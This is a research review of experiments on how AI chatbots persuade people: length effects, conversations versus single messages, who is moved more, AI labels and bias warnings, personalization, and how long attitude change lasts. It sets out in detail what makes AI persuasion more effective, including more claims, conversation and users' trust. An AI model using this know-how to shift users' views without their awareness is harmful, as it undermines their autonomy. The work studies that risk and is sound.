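Meaningless padding persuaded models nearly as well as real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have a strong bias toward length. Content still mattered. Adding another model's reasoning, which could contradict the argument, made the argument less persuasive than adding none.

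We can learn little about people from these results. A person who received a page of random text would probably assume that the software was broken, and even readable but absurd reasons backfired in the experiment by Landes and colleagues. People can also skim, lose patience or stop reading, whereas a model processes everything it receives. A model also has no interests or reputation at stake in the answer. Zhao and colleagues define persuasion between models as switching answers, because models don't have beliefs in the human sense.

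The bias matters when researchers or developers use a model in place of human readers, for example to choose the more persuasive of two drafts. The model could favour the longer draft even if the extra words would bore a person or make them suspicious.

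## One message or a conversation

In the largest experiments, a conversation with an AI changed attitudes more than a short AI-written message did, but smaller experiments have found no difference. Where conversation does better, the reason could be the back-and-forth or the amount of argument, since an AI can usually argue at greater length in a conversation.

### Two results that seem to conflict

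Hackenburg and colleagues compared messages with conversations in two of the three studies behind their *Science* article. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and others discussed a policy with the same model. Conversations across the studies lasted nine minutes on average. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52 percent) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply effects of about 7 points for the messages and 10 points for the conversations.

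Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against whatever view a participant started with, in one of four ways:

- **Generic message:** GPT-4 knew nothing about the reader.
- **Microtargeted message:** GPT-4 also received the reader's demographic details and political views.
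- **Direct persuasion:** GPT-4 argued its case over a six-turn conversation.
- **Motivational interview:** over six turns, GPT-4 used questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing their mind and added no new arguments.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Most versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, although Argyle and colleagues had expected each version in the list to have a larger effect than the one before it. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

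The sizes of the two results make them easier to reconcile. If a conversation is 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a message, and a message moves people by 2.5 to 4 pp, the conversation should add between 1.0 and 2.1 pp. Argyle and colleagues say that they could not reliably detect differences of 1 to 1.5 pp, so they could have missed an advantage in the lower part of the expected range. But the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, so their estimates show no sign of an advantage.

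Argyle and colleagues' conversations also differed from those in the *Science* study. Their treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes. For direct persuasion, they instructed GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. For the single messages, they instructed it to act as an expert in writing persuasive messages and gave it steps to follow, so six casual replies may contain little more argument than one carefully planned message.

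To check that the four versions made the same case, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence. The summaries were similar, which is reasonable evidence that the kind of argument stayed the same, but a one-sentence summary can't show how many supporting points a text contained.

### Counting changed answers

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, compared the two formats in a more natural setting. Their 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew, such as whether there should be a tax on foods high in saturated fat. One group then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on the messaging app Telegram, with no limit on the number or length of messages. Another group read one AI-written paragraph on each question. A third group chatted with a person, and a fourth read human-written paragraphs.

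| Source | Answers changed after a chat | Answers changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Human | 23.6% | 21.2% |

Havin and Kleinman conclude that reading a paragraph had as much influence as talking to a partner. But each group had only 50 people. By a rough calculation that treats a person's five answers as independent, the interval for the difference between the two AI groups runs from 6 points in favour of reading to almost 8 points in favour of chatting. A 40 percent advantage for conversation, like the one in the *Science* study, would be about 7 points, which is just inside that interval.

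The outcome measure is a bigger problem because it counts every changed answer, including changes away from the partner's view. The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without any arguments in between. If 15 percent of answers would have changed anyway, the AI's chats added only about 4 percentage points and its paragraphs about 3. People also changed their answers more often when they had disagreed with their partner at the start, and this pattern was stronger in chats. Chats could therefore have moved people more strongly toward their partner's view than paragraphs did, even though the total shares of changed answers were similar.

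The chats may not have contained much more argument, either. GPT-4o shortened each of the bot's messages and matched its style to the participant's. Havin and Kleinman acknowledge that the number of arguments varied between chats, and they call for experiments that control it.

### When the single message answers the reader

In the second study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested whether it takes a conversation to reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. One group of Americans had the usual three-round conversation with an AI, this time GPT-5.2. A second group read a single message that GPT-5.2 wrote in response to the reasons they had given for their belief. GPT-5.2 had almost the same instructions for both groups, except that the single message was not to end with a question. The single message was therefore much like the first message of a conversation, so the comparison shows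 roughly what two more rounds add.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message and by 1.4 in the control group. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1 percent ended below it after a conversation and 16.8 percent after a single message. After adjusting for initial ratings and subtracting the change in the control group, Costello and colleagues estimate that a single message had 79 percent of the effect of a conversation, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent.

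The interval is wide enough that the extra rounds could add nothing or account for two-fifths of the effect. The study had 80 percent power only for a difference of about 4.6 points, and the estimated difference was 2.8. More people dropped out of the conversations (5.1 percent) than out of the message condition (0.8 percent). If the people who left were harder to persuade, their absence would make conversation seem more persuasive than it is. Counting every dropout as unmoved raises the message's share of the effect only slightly, to about 82 percent.

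This result agrees with the *Science* study better than the headlines suggest. In that study, the 200-word messages had about 71 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and 66 percent with GPT-4.5, both within Costello and colleagues' interval. If the true share is higher for conspiracy theories, one reason could be that the single message already addressed the reader's own reasons for believing them.

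### More argument or more interaction?

To explain why a conversation persuades more, we need to know how much argument each group received. The table gives the figures reported in the main articles, with a dash where a figure is missing. The effects for the first two models are calculated from the published differences. The figure of 10 claims for GPT-4.5 is an estimate based on the assumption that the model used each of the study's eight strategies equally often.

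| AI and topic | Format | AI's words | Checkable claims | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, UK policy | Message | 200 | – | 7.2 pp |
| | Conversation | – | – | 10.1 pp |
| GPT-4.5, UK policy | Message | 200 | – | 6.9 pp |
| | Conversation | – | about 10 | 10.5 pp |
| GPT-5.2, conspiracy theories | Message | – | 19.0 | 10.3 points |
| | Conversation | – | 44.1 | 13.1 points |
| GPT-4, US policy | Generic message | – | – | about 2.5 to 4 pp |
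| | Direct persuasion | – | – | about 2.5 to 4 pp |
| GPT-4, Israeli policy | Message | One paragraph per question | – | 18.4% changed |
| | Conversation | – | – | 19.2% changed |

Only the conspiracy study reports claim counts for both formats, and its conversations contained 2.3 times as many claims as its messages. Because the format and the number of claims changed together, we can't separate their effects in this study.

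The extra claims could explain the whole difference. The experiment that held an AI to human length and speed gave an illustrative formula in which the loss is 3.73 × ln(claims before ÷ claims after). For the conspiracy study, this predicts

3.73 × ln(44.1 ÷ 19.0) = 3.73 × 0.842 = 3.1 points

The observed loss was 2.8. For GPT-4.5, the formula would account for all 3.60 pp if the 200-word message contained about 4 claims. This is plausible because GPT-4 made about 2 claims per 100 words in Costello and colleagues' first study. But the formula assumes that claims caused the earlier loss, so the close match shows only that the number of claims could explain the loss by itself.

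However, halving the AI's words in a three-round conversation did not detectably reduce the persuasive effect in the conspiracy experiments. If extra text adds so little on this topic, any true advantage of conversation over a single message must come from the exchange itself, for example because the AI can answer an objection the reader raises only after seeing the first reply.

Two kinds of conversation changed attitudes with little argument from the AI. In the *Science* study, the AI made very few factual claims when it used deep canvassing, but it still moved attitudes about as much as the 200-word messages did. This suggests that an exchange can make up for a shortage of facts, although the AI also made arguments that nobody could fact-check, and the comparison mixes different models. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, which removed the AI's own arguments more completely,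 often had weaker effects than the other versions but still changed attitudes on education.

### How to separate format from volume

A decisive experiment would use a fixed list of claims for each issue and assign people at random to one of five groups:

1. A short message with 5 claims.
2. A short conversation with the same 5 claims.
3. A long message with 20 claims.
4. The same long message in instalments. The participant types a reply after each one, but the next instalment ignores it.
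5. A long conversation in which the AI uses the same 20 claims and answers what the participant writes.

The two short versions would have the same word count as each other, as would the three long ones. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would measure the effect of length. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether slowing down to write replies helps, and comparing groups 4 and 5 would show whether getting an answer helps. Group 2 would show whether conversation matters more when the AI's argument is short.

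Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier assistant used prewritten counterarguments in much the same way, so the method is practical. But a fixed list prevents the AI from choosing facts to suit the person, and that ability may be one of the main benefits of a conversation. Researchers could measure that benefit by adding a sixth group whose AI could choose any 20 claims.

In the *Science* study, conversations had an advantage of about 3 percentage points over single messages. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a component half that size, the experiment would need about 1,400 people per group, or 8,400 for six groups, which is far fewer than the *Science* study recruited. This assumes that answers vary as much as in the car-ban example and that everyone gives a first rating.

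### Seven studies and three factors

Pooling existing studies might be an easier way to isolate the effect of conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 effect estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviation units and corrects for small samples. The pooled difference was 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which rules out a large average advantage for either side in these studies.

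The estimates varied a lot around the average, and chance would not explain about 76 percent of that variation (a statistic called *I*²). Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the topic could explain it, but none was statistically significant on its own. When they analysed all three together, the AI did 0.49 SD worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, and the three factors appeared to explain 82 percent of the variation between studies.

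They warn that this combined analysis may fit the data too closely. The problem is serious because each included study has its own combination of the three factors. The last column gives the AI's predicted advantage over humans, calculated from the combined analysis's published coefficients.

| Model | Format | Topic | Studies | Predicted advantage of AI (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or 3.5 | Message | Health | 1 | 0.17 |
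| GPT-3 or 3.5 | Message | Politics | 1 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 or 3.5 | Message | Other (propaganda) | 1 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 | Message | Health | 1 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 1 | 0.22 |
| Claude | Conversation | Politics | 1 | −0.02 |
| Claude | Conversation | Other (quiz) | 1 | −0.07 |

The analysis uses six coefficients to describe seven combinations, so it would fit almost any results well. GPT-4 is the only model that appears in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. The difference between the two formats for GPT-4, −0.05 − 0.22 = −0.27, therefore mixes the effect of format with the effect of topic.

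The analysis removes the effect of topic by subtracting the gap between health and politics in the GPT-3 studies, which is 0.17 − (−0.05) = 0.22. This gives −0.27 − 0.22 = −0.49, the published effect of format. The figure is correct only if the gap between topics is the same for GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the four studies differ in no other important way. But the GPT-4 health study tested stories, and the GPT-3 health study measured how effective people thought the messages were, while both politics studies measured attitudes.

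For the quiz in the last row, the combined analysis predicts that Claude would be slightly less persuasive than the human persuaders, but the quiz study, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), found that Claude was more persuasive.

Even if it were reliable, the coefficient for format would not show whether conversations persuade people more than single messages do. It measures whether the difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI depends on format, so if conversation made both more persuasive by the same amount, the meta-analysis would find no effect. None of the four message-versus-conversation comparisons described above was among its seven studies. A meta-analysis could estimate the advantage of conversation directly by pooling experiments like those four, which randomly assign people to read a message or talk to the same AI about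 the same topic.

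## Which people are moved more

If an AI conversation moves people by 10 points on average, some people move much more than that and others don't move at all. So far, researchers have found few traits, which they call moderators, that reliably predict this difference. People who already agree with the argument have less room to move, and people who trust AI seem to move somewhat more. Researchers still disagree about whether an AI is more persuasive when people recognise it as an AI.

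Moderators are hard to establish because comparing subgroups takes far more data than measuring an average. A study just large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its main effect would need 16 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size between the effects on two equal subgroups. Researchers also tend to test many traits at once. Anyone who tests 14 traits that are irrelevant and unrelated to one another, at the usual 5 percent threshold, has about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" moderator. It therefore matters whether researchers chose the traits in advance or searched the data afterwards.

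### Prior attitude and knowledge

The best-planned test comes from the 2026 contest between AI and expert human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues specified in advance 14 audience characteristics, covering demographics, politics and psychology, and tested whether each changed the AI's lead over humans. After they corrected for the number of tests, two of the 14 remained significant.

| Characteristic | AI's lead at the 25th percentile (pp) | AI's lead at the 75th percentile (pp) |
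|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement with the policy | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Prior knowledge of the issue | 7.0 | 5.4 |

The AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups formed by splitting the sample on each of the 14 characteristics.

The result for initial agreement may have little to do with how open people are to persuasion. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points. In an invented example, an AI always closes a quarter of the distance between a person's rating and 100, and a human persuader always closes an eighth. Someone who starts at 30 has 70 points left, so the AI moves them 17.5 points and the human 8.75, a lead of 8.75 for the AI. For someone who starts at 70, the AI moves them 7.5 points and the human 3.75, a lead of 3.75. A gap like the published one can therefore arise even if both people are equally receptive. Hackenburg and colleagues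 also mention this limited room for change as a partial explanation.

The two results also concern the AI's lead over human persuaders, which is different from how much the AI itself persuades people. A trait can change one without changing the other, as in these invented figures.

| Reader | AI's effect (pp) | Human's effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Older | 16 | 9 | 7 |
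| Less knowledgeable | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| More knowledgeable | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Here, age affected how far people moved but not the AI's advantage over human persuaders. That advantage was smaller among more knowledgeable people, even though the AI moved them as far as it moved less knowledgeable people. The smaller advantage therefore doesn't show that knowledgeable people resist AI, since human persuaders may have done better with them. The 12 non-significant results also don't show that those traits don't affect persuasion.

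Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

### Trust, thinking style and the importance of a belief

Costello and colleagues tested whether people's traits changed how much an AI persuaded them about conspiracy theories. They ran all these analyses after seeing the data. Most use the second study of *Just the Facts*, in which 336 people discussed their conspiracy theory with GPT-5.2 and 203 discussed something unrelated. The average effect was about 13 points. A positive number in the table means that the AI had a larger effect on people with more of the trait.

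| Trait | Change in effect, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI, per point on a 7-point scale | +2.1 (1.1 to 3.2) |
| Open-minded thinking, per SD | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |
| Importance of the belief, per SD | −2.4 (−5.4 to 0.6) |
| Friends and family who share the belief, per SD | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.2) |
| Having found earlier counterarguments weak, per SD | −3.5 (−6.4 to −0.6) |
| Education, per SD | −2.6 (−5.3 to 0.1) |
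| Age, per SD | −0.4 (−3.3 to 2.5) |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −4.5 (−10.2 to 1.2) |
| Woman rather than man | +8.3 (2.8 to 13.9) |

Trust in AI has the strongest support as a predictor of who is moved more. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people, including two they published in 2024 that had asked the same question. They estimate that the effect would be about 8.5 points larger for someone who rates their trust at 6 than for someone who rates it at 2. But the AI still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

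Open-minded thinking is the tendency to let evidence change one's beliefs. The finding that people who scored higher on it changed their minds more fits the idea that the AI works by supplying good counterevidence. But the finding comes from one of the 2024 experiments, which measured the trait about 12 days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds might have described themselves as more open-minded afterwards. That explanation is less likely because average scores were almost the same in the treatment and control groups. The statistics are also ambiguous, because the conventional test gives p = .009 while the Bayes factor of 1.09 is almost no evidence either way.

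The AI reduced belief by 9.8 points even among people who rated their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, compared with 14.7 points among the rest. The trend across the whole importance scale was not statistically significant.

The effect could be much smaller among people whose friends all agree with them, but the data are too imprecise to tell. Participants rated how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The effect was an estimated 6.5 points smaller at 100 than at 0, with an interval from 18.8 points smaller to 6.0 points larger. There was still an effect among the quarter of people with the highest ratings, whose belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

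The gender difference shows why results found by searching the data afterwards need checking. At p = .003, it would remain significant after a strict correction for a dozen tests. But Costello and colleagues found no sign of it in their first study (p = .91) or in either of the 2024 experiments (p = .96 and .63). The difference was probably a fluke. The results for open-mindedness and weak counterarguments have less evidence behind them and haven't had a similar check. Age made no detectable difference here and no clear difference in the Japanese trolley experiment.

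People also form their trust before an experiment begins, so something correlated with it, such as experience with good AI answers, could cause the larger effect. Landes and colleagues changed trust experimentally by having a chatbot give useless advice first, and its later moral advice influenced people just as much. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, research that Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington presented in 2025 suggests that people who know more about how AI models work are less susceptible to them. Teaching people how models work might protect them, but people who already understand AI may differ from others in many other ways that could explain the result.

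### Does it help to be recognised as an AI?

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people are told about their partner. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both groups, a language model instructed to change the participants' minds wrote the replies.

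People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Arguing back makes people harder to persuade because they think of more reasons for what they already believe. The proposed explanation for why they argued less is that people enjoy changing somebody's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded.

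People who argued less were also persuaded more, but this is weak evidence for this explanation, since someone who finds an argument convincing has less to object to. Three changes to the experiment provide better evidence. When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI label's advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The AI label also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer.

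Two experiments on conspiracy theories gave different results on whether people are moved less when they think they are talking to an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes one by Boissin and colleagues, in which belief fell whether or not people thought their partner was an AI. In the other, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that was labelled as either an AI or a human but had the same instructions. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had predicted a difference in the opposite direction.

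| Experiment | Topic | Label that persuaded more |
|---|---|---|
| Tomaino and Jung | Everyday opinions | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories of many kinds | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human |

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, which affects them personally, and that attitudes to AI had become more negative by the time of their study. Participants rated the AI-labelled partner as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide. They counterargued slightly more with the AI label, though not significantly so (p = .06), so the explanation from the exercise debates doesn't apply here. The two studies also described the human partner differently. Tomaino and Jung presented theirs as just another participant, whereas Ballot and colleagues used a communication student, a journalist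 or a social worker in training, whom people may have considered better informed.

The advantage that Ballot and colleagues found for the human label is also uncertain in size, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Judging by the group sizes, that is about a third of everyone given the human label. If they reacted like people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would cut the advantage from 5.9 points to about 4.0. If their beliefs changed no more than the control group's, it would fall to 1.4. The excluded people resembled the rest in initial belief, age and education, but people who doubt a cover story may still be harder to persuade.

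In an earlier debate experiment, by contrast, people who believed they were debating an AI were more likely to shift their opinions, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. About three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI. But the experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who lost an argument may have preferred to believe that their opponent was an AI.

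In the contest by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat the experts even though participants didn't know whether their partner was human, so recognizing that they're talking to an AI can't be the main reason people are persuaded by it.

### Labels and warnings

Labelling a written message as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't reduce persuasion, and the transparency experiment described at the start also found little or no effect. This is compatible with the exercise debates, where the label no longer mattered once people couldn't reply.

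Warning people about an AI's motives can have a larger effect, depending on the warning, but neither of the two warnings tested in the first study of *Just the Facts* had a detectable one. A moderate reduction in persuasion is still possible. When participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their mind, belief fell by 1.8 points less than without the warning (interval 6.1 less to 2.5 more). When they were told that they would be debating the AI, belief fell by 0.7 points more (interval 3.6 less to 4.9 more). The debate result suggests that giving people a reason to argue doesn't always protect them from persuasion.

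A warning that the AI is on the other political side clearly did reduce persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' consensus over three rounds. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

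- **Blank:** no information about bias.
- **General bias:** AI models can be biased, and their developers try to correct this.
- **Light warning:** ChatGPT's training data lean toward sources on the side of the party the participant opposes.
- **Heavy warning:** the same, plus information about the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party.

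Agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning reduced the change by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40), in a comparison that DiGiuseppe and Robison had planned in advance. Both partisan warnings differed significantly from the general one, so the mention of bias alone doesn't explain the smaller change. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34 percent reversed their view after the blank screen and 22 percent after the heavy warning.

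The true loss may be somewhat larger than 28 percent. The researchers selected people who held a misconception, and everyone in the study had a conversation about theirs, so regression to the mean would account for part of the 1.20-point drop. If agreement would have fallen by 0.20 points anyway, the AI's own effect was 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the heavy one, a loss of 34 percent that still leaves most of the effect.

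Participants who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued more, according to a language model that compared pairs of transcripts. In both this experiment and the exercise debates, people who argued back more were persuaded less. But the warning also lowered trust in AI, which could reduce persuasion even if people never typed an objection.

The warnings affected Democrats and Republicans similarly, as far as one can tell from the data. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no evidence that the warnings' effect depended on people's earlier trust in AI, knowledge of the topic or strength of party loyalty. This doesn't conflict with the finding that people who trust AI are easier to persuade, because a warning might reduce persuasion by the same proportion in people who trust AI and people who don't, even if the arguments persuade the first group more.

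### Arguments tailored to the reader

If different people respond to different arguments, an AI that knows something about a reader should be able to choose more persuasive ones. PsyPost quotes an example of presenting the same policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data:

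1. They gave the model the person's first rating and a written explanation of it.
2. They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details, such as age, gender and party.
3. They used the same data to train the reward model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any study. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalization, without requiring any personal data.

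Relevance to the reader may still matter despite this small gain, because all the participants were in a conversation, where they could tell the AI what worried them and it could respond. The experiments therefore measured how much personal data added to what the AI learned during the conversation. Advance information might help more with a single message, since the writer never hears from the reader. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over generic ones, and in the flood-barrier experiment, references to people's jobs and hobbies made a neutral assistant less persuasive.

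An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some debaters basic personal details about their opponent. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that its opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81 percent higher than with a human debater (interval 26 to 161). Without them, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

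If each side would otherwise win half the time, an 81 percent increase in the odds raises one side's chance of winning only from 50 to 64 percent, because the odds go from 1 to 1 to 1.81 to 1. The figure also compares GPT-4 with humans, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person. The *Science* study isolates the effect of the data by comparing conversations with and without them, and it includes far more people, so its estimate is the better guide to what personal data add to a conversation.

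### Whether length works differently for different readers

The theory of involved and uninvolved readers predicts that an argument's length impresses careless readers, while only its quality impresses careful ones. Very few studies of AI arguments have tested this kind of prediction. Experiments that shorten an AI's messages measure the average loss of persuasion across all readers, and studies that look for differences between readers compare an AI argument with a control task or a human persuader rather than with a longer or shorter AI argument.

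Long, fact-filled messages may work best on people who can't easily judge them, but the closest evidence is indirect. The AI wrote much longer messages than the human persuaders, and its advantage over them was larger among people who knew less about the issue. Similarly, in the 1985 experiment by Wood and colleagues, extra length seemed to sway only the least knowledgeable students. However, the AI also differed from the humans in speed and skill, and the 1985 result was only suggestive.

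The closest evidence for conspiracy theories comes from Costello and colleagues, who plot the fall in belief against people's initial belief for several versions of the AI, including the baseline and the Concise one. The plot is only descriptive, and the Concise group had 137 people, or about 27 in each fifth of the belief range.

A proper test would measure people's knowledge or involvement first, then randomly assign them a long or a short version of the same argument. If answers vary as much as assumed in the car-ban example and everyone also gives a rating before reading, an experiment with about 1,500 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point advantage for the long version. It would need about 6,100 people to detect a difference between groups if the advantage were 3 points for less knowledgeable readers and 1 point for the others. The *Science* study shows that samples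 of this size are feasible, but it randomised the AI's strategy, not the length of its arguments.

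## Lasting change and behaviour

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings people gave minutes after seeing an argument. Follow-up surveys on policy attitudes suggest that around 40 percent of an AI conversation's effect remains after a month, and about a seventh after most of a year. Facts about an issue are good at changing attitudes, but experiments that record behaviour suggest they aren't especially good at getting people to act.

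### One month later

In the first study behind their *Science* article, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o or read one of its 200-word messages. The share of an effect that lasts is

*share kept* = later effect ÷ immediate effect

For the first round of conversations, this is 3.17 ÷ 8.80, or 36 percent. The table also includes the longer follow-up to the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders.

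| Treatment | Delay | Effect at first (pp) | Later effect (95% interval) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round (10 issues) | 1 month | 8.80 | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Conversation, second round (hundreds of issues) | 1 month | 8.99 | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| 200-word message | 1 month | 6.05 | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |
| AI in the 2026 contest | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
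| Human persuaders in the 2026 contest | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

In the comparison most relevant to length, the conversation was 2.9 percentage points more persuasive than the 200-word message right after the experiment. A month later, its lead had fallen to about 0.1 points, a statistically significant drop (p = .019). So the extra persuasion from a longer exchange with more argument may not have lasted.

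The lead got smaller, but the data aren't precise enough to show whether a conversation's effect fades faster than a message's or both fade at the same rate. By a rough calculation, the interval for the remaining lead extends almost 2 points either way. If the conversation and the message had both kept 40 percent of their effects, the lead would have shrunk to about 1.2 points, which is well inside that interval.

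In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, and contacted participants again more than a month later. They estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference persisted (34 percent, interval 23 to 44). The summary article *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports an initial change of 2 to 3 points out of 100, so about 1 point or less would have remained.

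The estimate of a third also relies on a questionable method. Lin and colleagues tested whether people who moved further during the conversation were still further from their first rating at the follow-up, adjusting for that first rating. Random variation in people's answers can produce this pattern without any lasting persuasion. Suppose two people click 44 before the conversation, but one has a settled view of 44 and the other a settled view of 50, and the AI persuades neither. The second person will tend to click about 50 both right afterwards and a month later, which looks like a 6-point change that lasted in full. The simulations that Lin and colleagues used to check their method don't include this kind of error in the first rating.

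Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids the problem. In that comparison, 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. The study had little power to detect an effect of well under a point, so this result doesn't show that the effect had vanished.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the best-known earlier study, reported a more dramatic result. Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. According to the figures published in 2024, as reported by Nieman Lab, 2,190 people took part, their belief fell by 20 percent on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". In September 2026, the researchers added a correction file to the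 study's page on the data archive Dryad, which now gives 2,044 people for the main analyses.

Reductions in conspiracy beliefs might plausibly last longer than changes in policy attitudes, though nobody has compared the two directly. A person who learns why the Apollo flag seemed to wave loses a specific reason to believe the Moon landing was faked, and may not come across another for a long time. Someone who has just warmed to a car ban will keep hearing objections about delivery vans and parking from neighbours and the local paper. Changes in moral judgments may also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found a shift that was still there after two weeks, though in a very small sample.

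### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, about ten months after most people had taken part in their contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to rate the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers report that 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, though the rounded figures give 15 percent.

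Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost 60 percent of its size every month, only about 1 percent would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. But 1.9 points remained after ten months, which is 15 percent of the original effect, with an interval from roughly 3 to 26 percent. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models.

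Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattentive answers or by people telling researchers what they want to hear. I find this convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. The 11 points that disappeared could still include some answers given to please the researchers, along with real persuasion that wore off.

Little of one conversation's effect lasts, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found little effect from repeated exposure in a field experiment.

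### How dropout can distort the share that lasts

Of the 4,055 people who had discussed a policy in the contest, 2,782 (69 percent) answered the follow-up, and their answers may not represent the whole group's.

Suppose an AI moves 100 people by 10 points each. Months later, 50 of them are still 10 points higher and the other 50 are back where they started, so the true average effect is now 5 points. If 40 of those who kept the change answer the follow-up but only 20 of those who reverted do, perhaps because they have lost interest in the subject, the measured effect is 40 × 10 ÷ 60 = 6.7 points. It then appears that 67 percent of the original effect remains, instead of 50 percent.

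In both follow-ups, the researchers calculated the immediate and later effects from the same people. In the *Science* study, for instance, Hackenburg and colleagues included only participants who had answered both times. This prevents errors that arise when the people who return were easier or harder to persuade in the first place. It doesn't help in the example above, where everyone moved by the same amount at first and the difference arose later.

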